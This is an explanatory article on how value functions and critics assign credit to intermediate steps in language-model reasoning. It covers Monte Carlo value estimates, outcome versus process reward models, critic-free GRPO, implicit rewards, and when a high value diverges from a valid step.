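# Value functions as guides for intermediate steps in language-model reasoning

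## Reasoning as a chain of decisions and what a value function predicts

A value function is a tool from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and reward. It takes a situation and returns the reward a decision-maker can expect from then on. Researchers now apply value functions to language models that solve problems by writing out their reasoning. In this case, the situation is an unfinished solution, and the expected reward is the probability that the finished solution will have the right answer. With an accurate value function, one could judge an unfinished solution, abandon it if it is going badly, and credit the steps that helped.

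A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token and drawing one of them. A written solution is therefore a long series of choices, but in the usual training set-up it receives a single grade. A program compares the final answer with a reference answer and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the problem this creates, gives solution lengths of about 500 tokens for grade-school exercises and 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, averages about 23,000 tokens per problem on AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, so each grade has to cover about 23,000 choices.

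Reinforcement-learning researchers use the term credit assignment for the problem of working out which choices led to a result. A solution can be sound for pages and then go wrong through one slip, or contain a blunder and still reach the right answer. Training that applies the same grade to every token discourages the sound work in the first case and encourages the blunder in the second. Zhang calls this method a crude approximation that still works for shorter responses. The problem is worse for agents, models that act over many turns with tools such as a web browser, because a bad tool call at turn 3 receives the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it.

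### Policy, prefix and value

The *policy* is the language model that one wants to guide or train, seen as a rule that gives a probability to each possible next step. A *step* is whatever unit one chooses to add at a time: a token, a line or a longer segment. The *prefix* is the problem together with the reasoning written so far; reinforcement learning calls it the state and writes it *s*. The *outcome reward* is the single score at the end, here 1 or 0. The *value* of a prefix is then

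V(s) = the probability that the policy, continuing from s, reaches a correct final answer.

With rewards of 1 and 0, the expected reward and the probability of success are the same number. (Some systems score a failure as −1, in which case a success probability p appears as a value of 2p − 1.)

A value depends on both the prefix and the policy that continues it, so the same half-finished solution can have a value of 0.9 for a strong model and 0.1 for a weak one. It predicts how likely the policy is to reach a correct answer, and reflects the correctness of the steps so far only indirectly. A prefix containing a false statement can have a high value if the policy usually catches such errors, and even a prefix with no errors can have a low value if the policy rarely finds the remaining steps.

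An example with invented numbers shows how values behave. Suppose a small model has to count the two-digit numbers that are divisible by neither 2 nor 3. The correct answer is 30.

| What the model has just written | Value of the prefix | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet, only the problem | 0.50 | |
| A good setup: start from the 90 two-digit numbers and subtract those divisible by 2 or by 3 | 0.70 | +0.20 |
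| A false claim: 45 + 30 = 75 numbers are divisible by 2 or by 3 | 0.05 | −0.65 |
| A withdrawal: that sum counts the multiples of 6 twice | 0.60 | +0.55 |
| The finish: 75 − 15 = 60, and 90 − 60 = 30 | 1 | +0.40 |

The four changes add up to 0.50, which is the final result of 1 minus the starting value of 0.50, because each value in between is added once and subtracted once. The changes thus divide the gap between the final result and the result expected at the start among the steps. The false claim gets a large negative share even though the solution ends well. The sum would be the same with any values in the middle rows, so it doesn't show that the division is fair. Fairness depends entirely on whether those intermediate values are accurate.

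The *advantage* of a step is how much better it is than what the policy does on average from the same prefix. Suppose the policy opens with the good setup, worth 0.70, half the time and with a clumsier one, worth 0.30, the other half. The value of the bare problem is the average, 0.50, so the good setup has an advantage of +0.20 and the clumsy one −0.20. In pure text, a step's advantage equals the change in value, because the old prefix and the new step fully determine the new prefix. When an agent uses a web browser, the browser can return something unexpected, so the two are equal only on average.

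### Measuring a value and learning to predict it

The value of a prefix is the probability that a continuation sampled from it will end in a correct answer. The direct way to estimate this probability is to sample several continuations from the prefix, grade each final answer, and take the share that is correct. This share is a *Monte Carlo estimate*. *TPPO* (2026) uses such estimates at a series of points along a response, which shows how the value changes over the course of the reasoning. *Trust the Critic More* (2026) samples 16 continuations per prefix, sets the prefix aside if fewer than 8 of them yield a valid grade, and rounds the share to the nearest tenth.

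An estimate from 16 continuations is fairly coarse. If the true value is 0.50, the estimate will typically be off by about 0.12. If the true value is 0.05, as after the false claim above, all 16 continuations will fail about 44% of the time, making a bad prefix look hopeless. Each continuation may also run to thousands of tokens, so measuring every prefix of a long solution takes too much compute for ordinary training.

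A *critic* is a learned model that estimates the value of a prefix with little computation. The literature also calls it a value function, value model or value network. It is normally a language model with an added output that produces a number. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) distinguishes it from an ordinary reward model in two ways. A critic produces a value for every position of a response in a single pass over the text, and its training continues alongside the policy's because the values change whenever the policy does.

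A trained critic's output can change at plausible points in a solution. *S3AC* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, plots a critic's output along a real solution by a 35-billion-parameter model. The value rose when the response identified the candidate values and again when it settled on the term that the problem asked for, 4/5. The researchers chose this one solution as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often a critic is right about such moments.

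### Outcome and process reward models

A critic is easy to confuse with two other kinds of model. An *outcome reward model* learns from final correctness and scores complete responses. A *process reward model* learns from step labels, which come from human annotators or an automatic procedure, and scores individual steps. A critic learns from final correctness, like an outcome reward model, but gives a score at every point in the response.

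To train value models on outcomes, *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) needs only questions with known answers. A generator writes several solutions to each question, and each solution gets one label for whether its final answer is correct. For its process reward models, the paper instead uses Math-Shepherd, an existing data set with a label on each step.

The scores also differ in meaning. *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes process reward models, which judge the steps already written, from a critic, which forecasts where a prefix will end. In the example above, an ideal process reward model would mark the claim of 75 as wrong, and the later withdrawal would not change that mark. The critic's score of 0.60 after the withdrawal reflects the prospects of everything written so far. Similarly, a true but useless remark would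 count as a correct step for the process reward model but leave the critic's value unchanged.

In practice, these definitions overlap. Automatic step labels often come from sampling continuations after a step and checking whether they reach the right answer, so these labels are close to Monte Carlo estimates. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) treats outcome-trained value models, process reward models and Monte Carlo completion as alternative ways to score a partial path.

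### From board games to mathematics

Value functions are much older than language models. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the early 1990s, learned by playing against itself and predicting the winner from the board position. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo used a value network to evaluate positions in Go. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) still recommends Sutton and Barto's standard textbook for learning what a value function is, but warns that the book comes from an era of backgammon and Atari games.

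In 2021, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to written mathematics in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They had a language model write 100 solutions to each of about 7,500 grade-school problems and labelled each solution by its final answer alone. They then trained a second model, the verifier, on these labels to predict whether a solution was correct. At test time, the first model wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and the solution the verifier scored highest became the answer.

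By default, this verifier makes a prediction after every token, and Cobbe and his co-workers note that this amounts to a token-level value function. They compared it with a version that gives one score at the end. The token-level version learned more slowly at first but ended up better. They guessed that predicting after every token pushes the model to judge the reasoning throughout, while the other version could memorise correct answers instead.

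They also showed five hand-picked solutions, with each token coloured by its predicted value. One starts well but then gives a total of $64 when the right sum is 64 + 16 + 8 = $88, and the score drops after the mistake. Another reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning and gets a low score. The verifier's training label would count that solution as correct, so the low score was a more accurate assessment of the reasoning than the label would have been.

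### Sutskever's case and the move away from critics

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) samples responses from the policy, then makes steps with a positive advantage more likely and steps with a negative advantage less likely, while limiting how much one update can change the policy. It normally trains a critic alongside the policy so that each token can receive its own credit.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has no critic. GRPO samples several responses to the same problem, compares each response's reward with the group's average, and gives every token in a response the same credit. If half the group fails on the divisibility problem, the solution in the table receives positive credit on every token, including those that state 75.

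Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now leads Safe Superintelligence, argued for value functions in a November 2025 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, titled *Ilya Sutskever*. In the naive way of training a reasoning model, the model takes thousands of actions or thoughts, produces a solution, and learns nothing until someone grades it. A value function, he said, "lets you short-circuit the wait until the very end". A chess player who loses a piece knows that something went wrong without finishing the game. Likewise, a model may explore a direction in a proof or a program and conclude after a thousand steps that it is unpromising. That conclusion could already serve as a training signal for the decision, a thousand steps earlier, to take that direction.

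Sutskever conceded in the same interview that value functions did not play a very prominent role in current practice, and published reports support this. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training with GRPO, which needs no critic. A critic is usually about as large as the policy, so it adds a great deal of memory and computation. Predicting the final reward from a partial response is also hard, especially with long reasoning, because the model may later revise or contradict what it wrote at first. The report adds, however, that carefully tuned PPO came close to GRPO on a mathematics test. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists GRPO as the method behind Skywork-OR1, Light-R1 and DeepScaleR, three open attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's results. In October 2026 Shen and co-workers still described critic-free methods as widely used, citing that year's reports from DeepSeek, Kimi and Xiaomi.

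When Patel put DeepSeek's objection to Sutskever, he answered that it "sounds like such lack of faith in deep learning." He said the prediction might be difficult but that deep learning could do it, an expectation he offered no experiment to support. Chess is also an easier case for value functions than written reasoning, because a lost piece stays lost, whereas a model can take back a false claim, as the jump from 0.05 to 0.60 in the example illustrates.

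The value is still meaningful when the policy revises its reasoning, because it already accounts for recoveries. A value of 0.05 after a mistake, for example, includes the one continuation in twenty that recovers. But frequent revision makes mistakes harder for a critic to detect. If the policy catches nine mistakes out of ten, the value falls only slightly after a mistake, whereas it would fall sharply under a weaker policy. DeepSeek's argument is therefore best read as a claim that estimating the value is difficult and resource-intensive, which better training could in principle overcome.

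Some developers have since returned to critics. Z.ai trained earlier GLM models with GRPO but switched to PPO with a critic for GLM-5.2, its open model for coding and long agent tasks. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, the tasks ran so long that the team split individual attempts into pieces, which made averaging over a group awkward. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which needs one response per problem and a well-trained critic. As its title suggests, *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) also favours a return to critics. Only a minority of developers currently use critics, but at least one large production model was trained with one.

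### Three open questions

Training on final outcomes gives every prefix of a response the same label. The solution in the table ended correctly, so every prefix of it is labelled 1, including the one that stops at the false claim, which should be valued at 0.05. The critic can learn a lower value for that prefix only from other responses that make a similar claim and fail. Two responses of 23,000 tokens almost never share a long prefix, so the critic has to generalise from similar prefixes.

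A critic can favour solution paths that the policy already knows. If an unusual approach would solve a problem in a few lines, but the policy gets it wrong nineteen times out of twenty, its value is 0.05. The false claim has the same value, so a procedure that keeps only high-value prefixes will discard both.

Sutskever made a modest claim for value functions, that "anything you can do with a value function, you can do without", only more slowly. On that view, a critic must speed up learning enough to justify using a second large model. Some advocates of critics hope they will also help the model find correct solutions to problems it almost never solves unguided.

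## How a final pass or fail trains a score for every step

A critic trained on outcomes learns from solutions that a program has graded 1 or 0 by their final answers, so nobody has to judge individual steps. In *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Gao and Wang (2023) label every prefix of a solution with that solution's grade, so a correct eight-line solution yields eight training examples labelled 1. Training adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference between its score and the label. In its simplest form, the critic in PPO learns the same way, with one example per token.

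Many of these labels are wrong if they are read as judgements of steps. For example, the prefix that ends at the false claim in the divisibility problem is labelled 1. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe such a label more accurately in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, as a record of whether one particular continuation succeeded. From enough of these records, a critic can learn the probability that a continuation from a given prefix will succeed.

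### Why the best-fitting score is a probability

Suppose ten responses pass through the same prefix and seven of them succeed. The critic sees identical text ten times, so it gives the same score v each time. Its total squared error is

7(1 − v)² + 3v²

A score of 1 gives a total squared error of 3.0, a score of 0.5 gives 2.5, and a score of 0.7 gives the minimum, 2.1, because the derivative, 20v − 14, is zero at v = 0.7. Yu and colleagues prove that, in general, the score with the smallest error for any prefix is the share of successes among the sampled responses that begin with it. With more samples, this share approaches the prefix's value.

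Many critics are trained with cross-entropy instead, which is −ln v when the response succeeds and −ln(1 − v) when it fails. In the example, this loss is also lowest at 0.7. The two losses differ mainly in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. If the critic gives a prefix 0.01 and the response succeeds, the squared error is 0.98 and the cross-entropy is 4.6. The choice may matter little in practice, since *TPPO* trained the same critic with each loss and found almost no difference in how well the critic followed changes in value.

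Even a perfect critic has a training error above zero when the outcome is uncertain. If the true value of a prefix is p, a score of v has an average squared error of (v − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term doesn't depend on v, so at p = 0.7 even a perfect score has an error of 0.21. A critic whose training error falls to nearly zero on such prefixes has probably memorised how individual responses ended.

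The argument also requires that the responses come from the policy whose value one wants and are not filtered by result, but developers often filter them. Gao and colleagues sampled five solutions to each problem, kept only the problems with both correct and incorrect solutions, and took one correct and one incorrect solution from each. If the policy solves a problem 10% of the time, training on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions multiplies the odds of success by nine at every prefix, so the best-fitting score for a prefix with a true value of 0.05 is 0.32. Gao and colleagues therefore treat their scores as a way to tell good prefixes from bad ones rather than as calibrated probabilities.

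### Why prefixes have to resemble one another

The ten responses in the example shared a prefix, but long prefixes almost never repeat. If a prefix occurs only once, its success rate is just the label, 1 or 0, of the one response that contains it. A network that memorised every training response could reproduce all the labels without being able to predict the labels of new responses.

Critics can do better because they compute their scores from features that different texts share. Suppose 200 solutions to various counting problems add two overlapping groups without correcting for the overlap, and 10 of these solutions still reach the correct answer. The texts can all differ, but if the critic represents them as the same kind of situation, the best score for that situation is 10/200, or 0.05.

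The same pooling does harm when the critic's categories are too broad. A critic might detect that a solution has just stated a total, but not whether the total is right. It would then pool the 200 false totals with, say, 600 correct ones, of which 540 lead to correct answers. The best score for every prefix in the pool, including those with a false total, would be 550/800, or about 0.69. Changing the loss would not help, because 0.69 is the average result for the prefixes that this critic cannot distinguish. The regression argument guarantees only that the score is accurate on average over such a group, not for each prefix in it.

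Pooling can also make a helpful step look harmful. A phrase like "wait, let me check" may occur mostly in solutions that are already likely to fail. A critic that recognises the phrase but not what went wrong before it will learn that the phrase predicts failure, even if checking improves the odds. Some features are also much easier to learn than others. Most responses to a hard problem fail, so a critic can remove much of its error by estimating the problem's difficulty and giving every step the same score.

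### What a single step does to the odds

The effect of a step can be stated exactly with Bayes' rule. The odds of a prefix are its chance of success divided by its chance of failure, V/(1 − V), so a value of 0.70 means odds of 7 to 3. Suppose the policy extends prefix s with step a, which produces the prefix s′. Write P(a | s, success) for the share of successful continuations from s that begin with a, and P(a | s, failure) for the same share among failed ones. Then

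V(s′) = V(s) · P(a | s, success) / P(a | s)

1 − V(s′) = (1 − V(s)) · P(a | s, failure) / P(a | s)

Dividing the first line by the second cancels P(a | s), and taking logarithms gives

log-odds of s′ − log-odds of s = ln [ P(a | s, success) / P(a | s, failure) ]

A step therefore changes the log-odds of success by the log of the ratio between its probability in successful continuations and its probability in failed ones. This identity holds for a fixed policy, a final reward of 1 or 0, and values strictly between 0 and 1. *TPPO* derives it and builds a critic that sums one learned number per token.

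In the divisibility example, the false claim lowers the value from 0.70 to 0.05. The odds fall from 2.33 to 0.053 and the log-odds from 0.85 to −2.94, a change of −3.79. Since e^3.79 is about 44, the claim must be 44 times more likely in failed continuations than in successful ones. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 continuations from the good setup succeed and 300 fail. If 100 of the 1,000 make the false claim and 5 of those recover, the claim appears in 5 of 700 successes (0.7%) and 95 of 300 failures (32%), again a ratio of about 44.

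| Step | Value before and after | Change in log-odds | Where the step is more common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good setup | 0.50 to 0.70 | +0.85 | 2.3 times likelier in successes |
| False claim | 0.70 to 0.05 | −3.79 | 44 times likelier in failures |
| Withdrawal | 0.05 to 0.60 | +3.35 | 28.5 times likelier in successes |
| Finish | 0.60 to 1 | no finite number | occurs only in successes |

Log-odds and probabilities can rank steps differently. When a step lowers the value from 0.05 to 0.01, the probability falls by only 0.04, but the log-odds fall by 1.65, which means the step is about five times as likely to appear in failed solutions as in successful ones. The same change in log-odds would lower the value of a prefix from 0.50 to 0.16. Policy training normally uses differences in probability, so a blunder in a solution that is already likely to fail is penalized only slightly.

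The identity also shows that the filtering described above, which takes equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, adds the same constant to the log-odds of every prefix of a problem. For the problem solved 10% of the time, that constant is ln 9, or 2.2. A critic fitted perfectly to such data would therefore give the correct change in log-odds at every step, even though its values would be wrong.

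### Values from sampled continuations

Monte Carlo estimates, which measure one prefix at a time, can also be used directly as training targets. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) trains a verifier to predict these estimates, which are percentages, whereas a verifier trained on outcomes learns from labels of 0 or 1.

The main drawback is the computation required. In a typical case described in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024), sampling eight continuations from each step of a ten-step solution means generating 80 extra solutions. The researchers estimate the total computation at 38.8 times that of training an outcome reward model.

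Some data sets replace the percentage with a "hard" label, which is 1 if any continuation succeeds and so doesn't measure value. With eight continuations, a prefix with a value of 0.05 gets a label of 1 about a third of the time, and a prefix with a value of 0.30 gets it 94% of the time. Yuan and colleagues object to the percentages too, because a weak policy rarely solves hard problems, so sound steps get low percentages. The objection is fair if the goal is to judge whether a step is sound, but it doesn't show that the percentage misestimates the value, which is by definition that policy's success rate.

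Other methods combine the sources. *AutoPSV* (2024) first trains a model on outcomes by squared error, then measures how its score changes from one step to the next. It marks the first error where the score drops by more than a threshold, and uses these marks as labels for further training. This avoids the sampling, but any mistake in the first model's scores passes into the labels. *Direct Value Optimization* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) takes values either from a tree search, which samples and extends many partial solutions, or from a model trained on outcomes. It then trains the policy so that its probability of each step, relative to that of a frozen copy, matches the change in value.

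### Values from the ratio of two language models

The relation between probabilities and values can also work in the other direction, with the values coming out of the probabilities. Yuan and colleagues start with two copies of a language model, train one and freeze the other as a reference. They define the score of a complete response y as

r(y) = β · ln [ π(y) / π_ref(y) ]

where π(y) is the probability that the trained copy assigns to the response, π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability, and β is a chosen scale. Training raises this score for correct responses and lowers it for incorrect ones, using one label per response. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the score is a sum with one term per token. Adding the terms up to some point gives a score for that prefix, and each token's own term can serve as its credit. The literature calls this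 an implicit reward model, because no part of the network is dedicated to producing a score. Used to pick the best of several sampled solutions, it outperformed the group's own version of Math-Shepherd with less than 1/38 of the training data.

What does the score of a prefix mean? Yuan and colleagues prove that it equals

β · ln ( average of e^(r(y)/β) )

where the average runs over all complete responses y that the reference model could write from that prefix. The proof is short. By definition, e^(r(y)/β) is the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y). This ratio is the ratio for the prefix times the ratio for the rest, and the ratio for the rest averages exactly 1 under the reference model.

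This is an exponential average of the outcome reward, although the paper calls it an exact expectation. It gives extra weight to high scores. As the group's second result shows, it lies between the plain mean and the maximum, approaching the mean as β grows and the maximum as β shrinks. If half the continuations score 1 and half score 0, the plain mean is 0.50, while the exponential average is 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.97 at β = 0.05, the setting in the group's experiments. The formula also holds for any two language models, trained or not. It relates a prefix's score to the scores the same two models would give complete responses, but it doesn't establish whether those scores match the true outcomes.

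Gao and colleagues criticize the method because a label on a complete response constrains only the sum of its token terms, and that sum can be divided among the tokens in many ways. This criticism is compatible with the proof. If the correct score of every possible response were known, the formula would determine the token terms. But training supplies only a handful of responses per problem, so the division remains largely undetermined.

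To fix this, they return to the regression argument, keeping the ratio of two models but fitting its running average to the final result at every prefix, not just at the end. They tested the change on ProcessBench, a benchmark for locating errors in written solutions. The F1 score (a combined measure of accuracy, here out of 100) rose from 25.4 to 39.1 with Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, and from 42.2 to 45.6 with the larger Qwen3-8B. On the larger model, the two methods were almost equal at picking the best complete solution, at 46.7 and 46.8. Training on complete responses had thus worked well for judging complete responses but less well for judging steps.

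Implicit models may also have trouble generalising between similar texts. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared them with models that have a separate scoring layer, using the same data and six base models for both. The implicit models were usually less accurate on paraphrased or translated responses. Raising the implicit score of one response can leave the score of a paraphrase unchanged or even lower it, because the two consist of different tokens. On new domains, such as mathematics and code after training on general chat, implicit models did as well or better. The tests used complete responses, but the weakness with paraphrases matters for critics, which have to recognise the same situation in different words.

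The same paper also rules out the explanation that an implicit model must learn to solve a problem before it can judge solutions. The researchers trained one to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. On new networks, it distinguished valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, but it never produced a valid route itself.

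Two training methods use implicit values while the policy is learning. One is PRIME, introduced by Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*. Its scoring model starts as a copy of the policy and learns from each new batch of graded responses. PRIME adds this model's score for each token to the final reward. The group also tried using the scores as an ordinary critic, subtracting them from the final reward as a baseline. After 240 training steps, the average over seven mathematics and coding benchmarks was 36.0 without the scores, 36.6 with them as a baseline and 37.8 with them as a reward. The scoring model was therefore slightly more useful as a source of rewards than as a value function.

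Kang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *VIMPO*, dispense with the separate scoring model and take the values from the policy itself. They consider a policy that maximises its expected reward minus a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from a frozen reference model. For the best such policy, every token before the last satisfies

V(s′) − V(s) = β · ln [ π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ] − β · KL(s)

where KL(s) is the average of the log ratio over the tokens that the policy might write next. Subtracting it makes the changes average zero at each prefix, as advantages should. The formula gives only changes in value, so the method needs a starting point, for which it uses the average reward of a group of responses to the same problem. It counts only reward still to come, which makes the value zero once the response has received its grade. Training therefore pushes the sum of the right-hand terms towards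 the response's reward minus the group average. If half the group succeeds, the terms of a correct response should add up to +0.5 and those of an incorrect one to −0.5.

This training target again determines only a total. The formula is exact only for the best policy, but Kang and colleagues apply it to one that is still learning. Their method averaged 39.5 on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.4 for GRPO. When they flipped a quarter of the training rewards at random, the gap widened from 2.1 to 3.7 points, with scores of 35.9 and 32.2. They ran each experiment once, on a model with 4 billion parameters, and did not compare the method with a well-tuned PPO critic. The results are encouraging for assigning credit to individual tokens without a critic, but they don't show that the implied values are accurate.

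### How much step labels add in theory

If outcomes are all one has, how many more examples does learning take than it would with a reward for each step? Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, answer this for an idealised learner. Each response has H steps, each step has a true reward, and the outcome is the sum of these rewards. The learner has a fixed data set of n responses from one policy and sees only the totals. From a list of M candidate reward functions, it picks the one whose step rewards add up most closely to the observed totals, by squared error. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error in predicting the average total reward of any given policy is then at most a constant times

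H^(3/2) · √( C · ln(M/δ) / n )

C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, over all combinations of state and step, of how often the new policy visits a combination to how often the policy that produced the data does. If the new policy takes a step that never appears in the data, C is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

To keep the guaranteed error constant, the amount of data n must grow with the cube of the length H. Increasing the length from 500 tokens to 23,000, a factor of 46, multiplies the required data by about 97,000. Jia and colleagues consider this growth modest because the usual worry about outcome labels was exponential growth. They conclude that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, up to polynomial factors in the length, and that any gap seen in practice probably comes from the algorithms.

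The result depends on different paths meeting in the same state. For example, a task might have 20 steps, each with two options that lead to the same next state. The data come from random choices, and the new policy always picks the first option. Each first option is twice as common under the new policy as in the data, so C is 2. The complete sequence of 20 first options is 2^20, or about a million, times as common. Earlier analyses tended to depend on the larger number, and the theorem replaces it with the smaller one. It can do so because the data combine many beginnings with many endings at each meeting point. If the learned rewards for the beginnings were wrong by varying amounts, the totals could not all fit the data.

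In text, different paths never reach the same state, since a prefix contains everything written so far. Jia and colleagues acknowledge in a passage on preference training that, with token prefixes as states, coverage of single steps essentially becomes coverage of whole responses. In the example, this raises C from 2 to about a million. Getting C back down would require treating different texts as the same state, such as all solutions that have correctly reduced the problem to 90 − 60. The theorem then depends, like the regression argument, on a representation that groups prefixes by what matters for the rest of the solution, and it gives no reason to expect that a neural network will find one.

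The theorem's other assumptions also differ from practice. The true reward function must be on the learner's list, and the learner must find the exact best fit. The data must come from a fixed policy, whereas a PPO critic learns from a policy that keeps changing. The paper leaves that case to future work. The bound also concerns average totals. Moving reward from one step to the next can leave every total unchanged, so a small error in the totals doesn't mean the learner has found the faulty step.

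"Process supervision" also has a narrow meaning here, which is that the learner sees step rewards that add up to the outcome. When only the final answer earns a reward, every earlier step has a reward of zero, and seeing those zeros adds no information. A human annotator who marks the claim of 75 as false provides a different kind of information, so the theorem doesn't establish whether such marks would help a critic find errors.

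The paper's second result is that if a policy's advantages serve as step rewards, the behaviour that maximises them also maximises the original reward, provided that the advantages are accurate. Using the values of the successive prefixes as step rewards can favour a failed solution over a correct one. Suppose a failed solution and a correct one both start from a problem with a value of 0.5. The failed solution's prefixes have values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0, which add up to 1.8, while the correct solution's have values of 0.3, 0.3 and 1, which add up to only 1.6. The changes in value add up to −0.5 for the failed solution and +0.5 for the correct one.

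## Whether a high score means a correct step

A perfect critic gives the probability that a particular policy will reach the accepted answer. Readers of step scores usually also want to know whether the step is valid, meaning that it follows from the problem and what the solution has already established. High scores and valid steps often go together, because mistakes tend to lead to failure. How far they diverge depends on the policy, the problem and the check on the final answer.

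### When value and validity diverge

Let q be the chance of success from a prefix that contains no error, and suppose the next step is wrong. With probability r, the policy later repairs the error and then succeeds as often as before. Otherwise the error stays, and the policy still reaches the accepted answer with probability e, perhaps because a second mistake cancels the first. The value after the error is rq + (1 − r)e, so the error lowers the value by

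(1 − r)(q − e)

The drop is large only if repairs are rare, the policy would probably have succeeded without the error, and unrepaired errors usually lead to wrong answers. The invented numbers below show what happens when one of these conditions fails.

| Situation | q | r | e | Value before and after the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary slip | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.70 to 0.05 |
| Slip that the policy usually repairs | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.70 to 0.63 |
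| Problem that the policy can hardly ever solve | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.01 to 0.0005 |
| Faulty reasoning that usually gives the accepted answer | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.70 to 0.65 |

All four steps are equally wrong, but a perfect critic's score would drop sharply only for the first. The critic would also give a near-zero score to an error-free prefix on the very hard problem, because the policy can't solve that problem even from a correct start.

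Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *InT*, measured how a wrong step changes the success rate on olympiad-level problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed in all of 128 attempts. The model compared its failed attempts with a reference solution and identified the first wrong step in each. Continuations from just before that step succeeded 0.0726% of the time, and continuations from just after it 0.0713%. The error barely changed the value because the value was already near zero. When the model replaced the wrong step with a corrected one, the success rate rose to 1.56%. Much of that rise came from the reference solution, since corrections written without it reached only 0.171%.

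The numbers q, r and e all depend on the policy, so the first two rows of the table could describe the same mistake made by a weak model and a strong one. A step's validity doesn't depend on the policy, so no single policy's value can measure it directly. Some training methods use the differences in value between policies by measuring progress under a different policy.

### The first comparisons with step labels

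*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer. In the problem, Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the question is how many masks he uses every two days. The model correctly finds six masks a day, then writes that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplies by two and gets 12, so the final-answer check accepts the solution.

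A DeepMind team measured how often a 70-billion-parameter model reached right answers through faulty reasoning on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They trained one version only on whether its final answers were right and another to imitate human-written solutions. The two gave wrong answers almost equally often, on 23.5% and 22.3% of the problems. But among solutions with right answers, raters found faulty reasoning in 19.8% from the outcome-trained version and 11.4% from the version trained on human solutions. The raters often disagreed. The rates were 7.9% and 4.8% when counting only errors that both raters saw, and 31.7% and 18.0% when counting errors that either saw.

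Uesato and his co-workers also trained a model to predict, after every step, whether the final answer would be right. This model is a critic, though they call it something else. Its predictions agreed with human labels for whether the steps so far were correct 85% of the time, but with outcome labels, the kind it was trained on, only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for the model than working out the final answer.

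Part of the gap may have a simpler cause. Suppose a solution has four sound steps, then a fifth with an error that makes the final answer wrong. The human labels are four passes and a fail, while the outcome labels are five fails. A critic can't predict a mistake the policy hasn't made yet, so a reasonable prediction will often match the human labels on the first four steps.

The critic did help weed out bad reasoning. When it chose among 96 solutions from the imitator, the share of right answers with faulty reasoning fell from 11.4% to 4.4%, close to the 3.5% with a process reward model. This measure covers only solutions with right answers, so the critic must have learned something about the reasoning itself. Uesato and colleagues warn that the finding may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. This is especially true of grade-school problems.

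Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI used MATH, a set of much harder competition problems, in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They collected PRM800K, a data set of about 800,000 human step labels on 75,000 solutions. A process reward model trained on it solved 78.2% of 500 test problems by choosing among many sampled solutions. An outcome reward model did only slightly better than a majority vote. On 234 questions from recent exams, the process model solved 72.9%, the outcome model 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

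The process model learned from human labels, mostly on wrong solutions that an earlier process model had rated highly, while the outcome model learned from a larger random sample. So the researchers ran a second comparison in which smaller models trained on identical solutions. The large process model replaced the human labellers and labelled either each step up to the first error or the solution as a whole. A third set of labels came from checking the final answer.

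Step labels gave the best results at every amount of data, followed by the large model's single verdicts on whole solutions, then final-answer checks. This ordering points to two weaknesses of outcome labels. They don't show where a solution went wrong, and they count solutions that reach the right answer by accident as correct. A better check on complete solutions would fix only the second weakness. However, Lightman and colleagues tested how well their models picked solutions with right answers, which only indirectly tests whether the models recognised valid steps.

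### Step labels from sampled continuations

Because human labels are expensive, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced them in *Math-Shepherd* with labels from sampled continuations. They defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, which is closer to value than to validity. A second model, the completer, wrote eight continuations from each step, and the step got a "hard" label of 1 if any of them reached the correct answer.

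The researchers checked the labels against 160 steps from GSM8K that they had marked by hand. With four continuations per step, the labels were 86% accurate. More continuations made them less accurate, because wrong steps got more chances to succeed. For a wrong step with a value of 0.10, the chance of at least one success rises from 34% with four continuations to 81% with sixteen. Labels that record the share of successes moved closer to the human judgements with more continuations. However, verifiers trained on the two kinds of labels performed about equally well.

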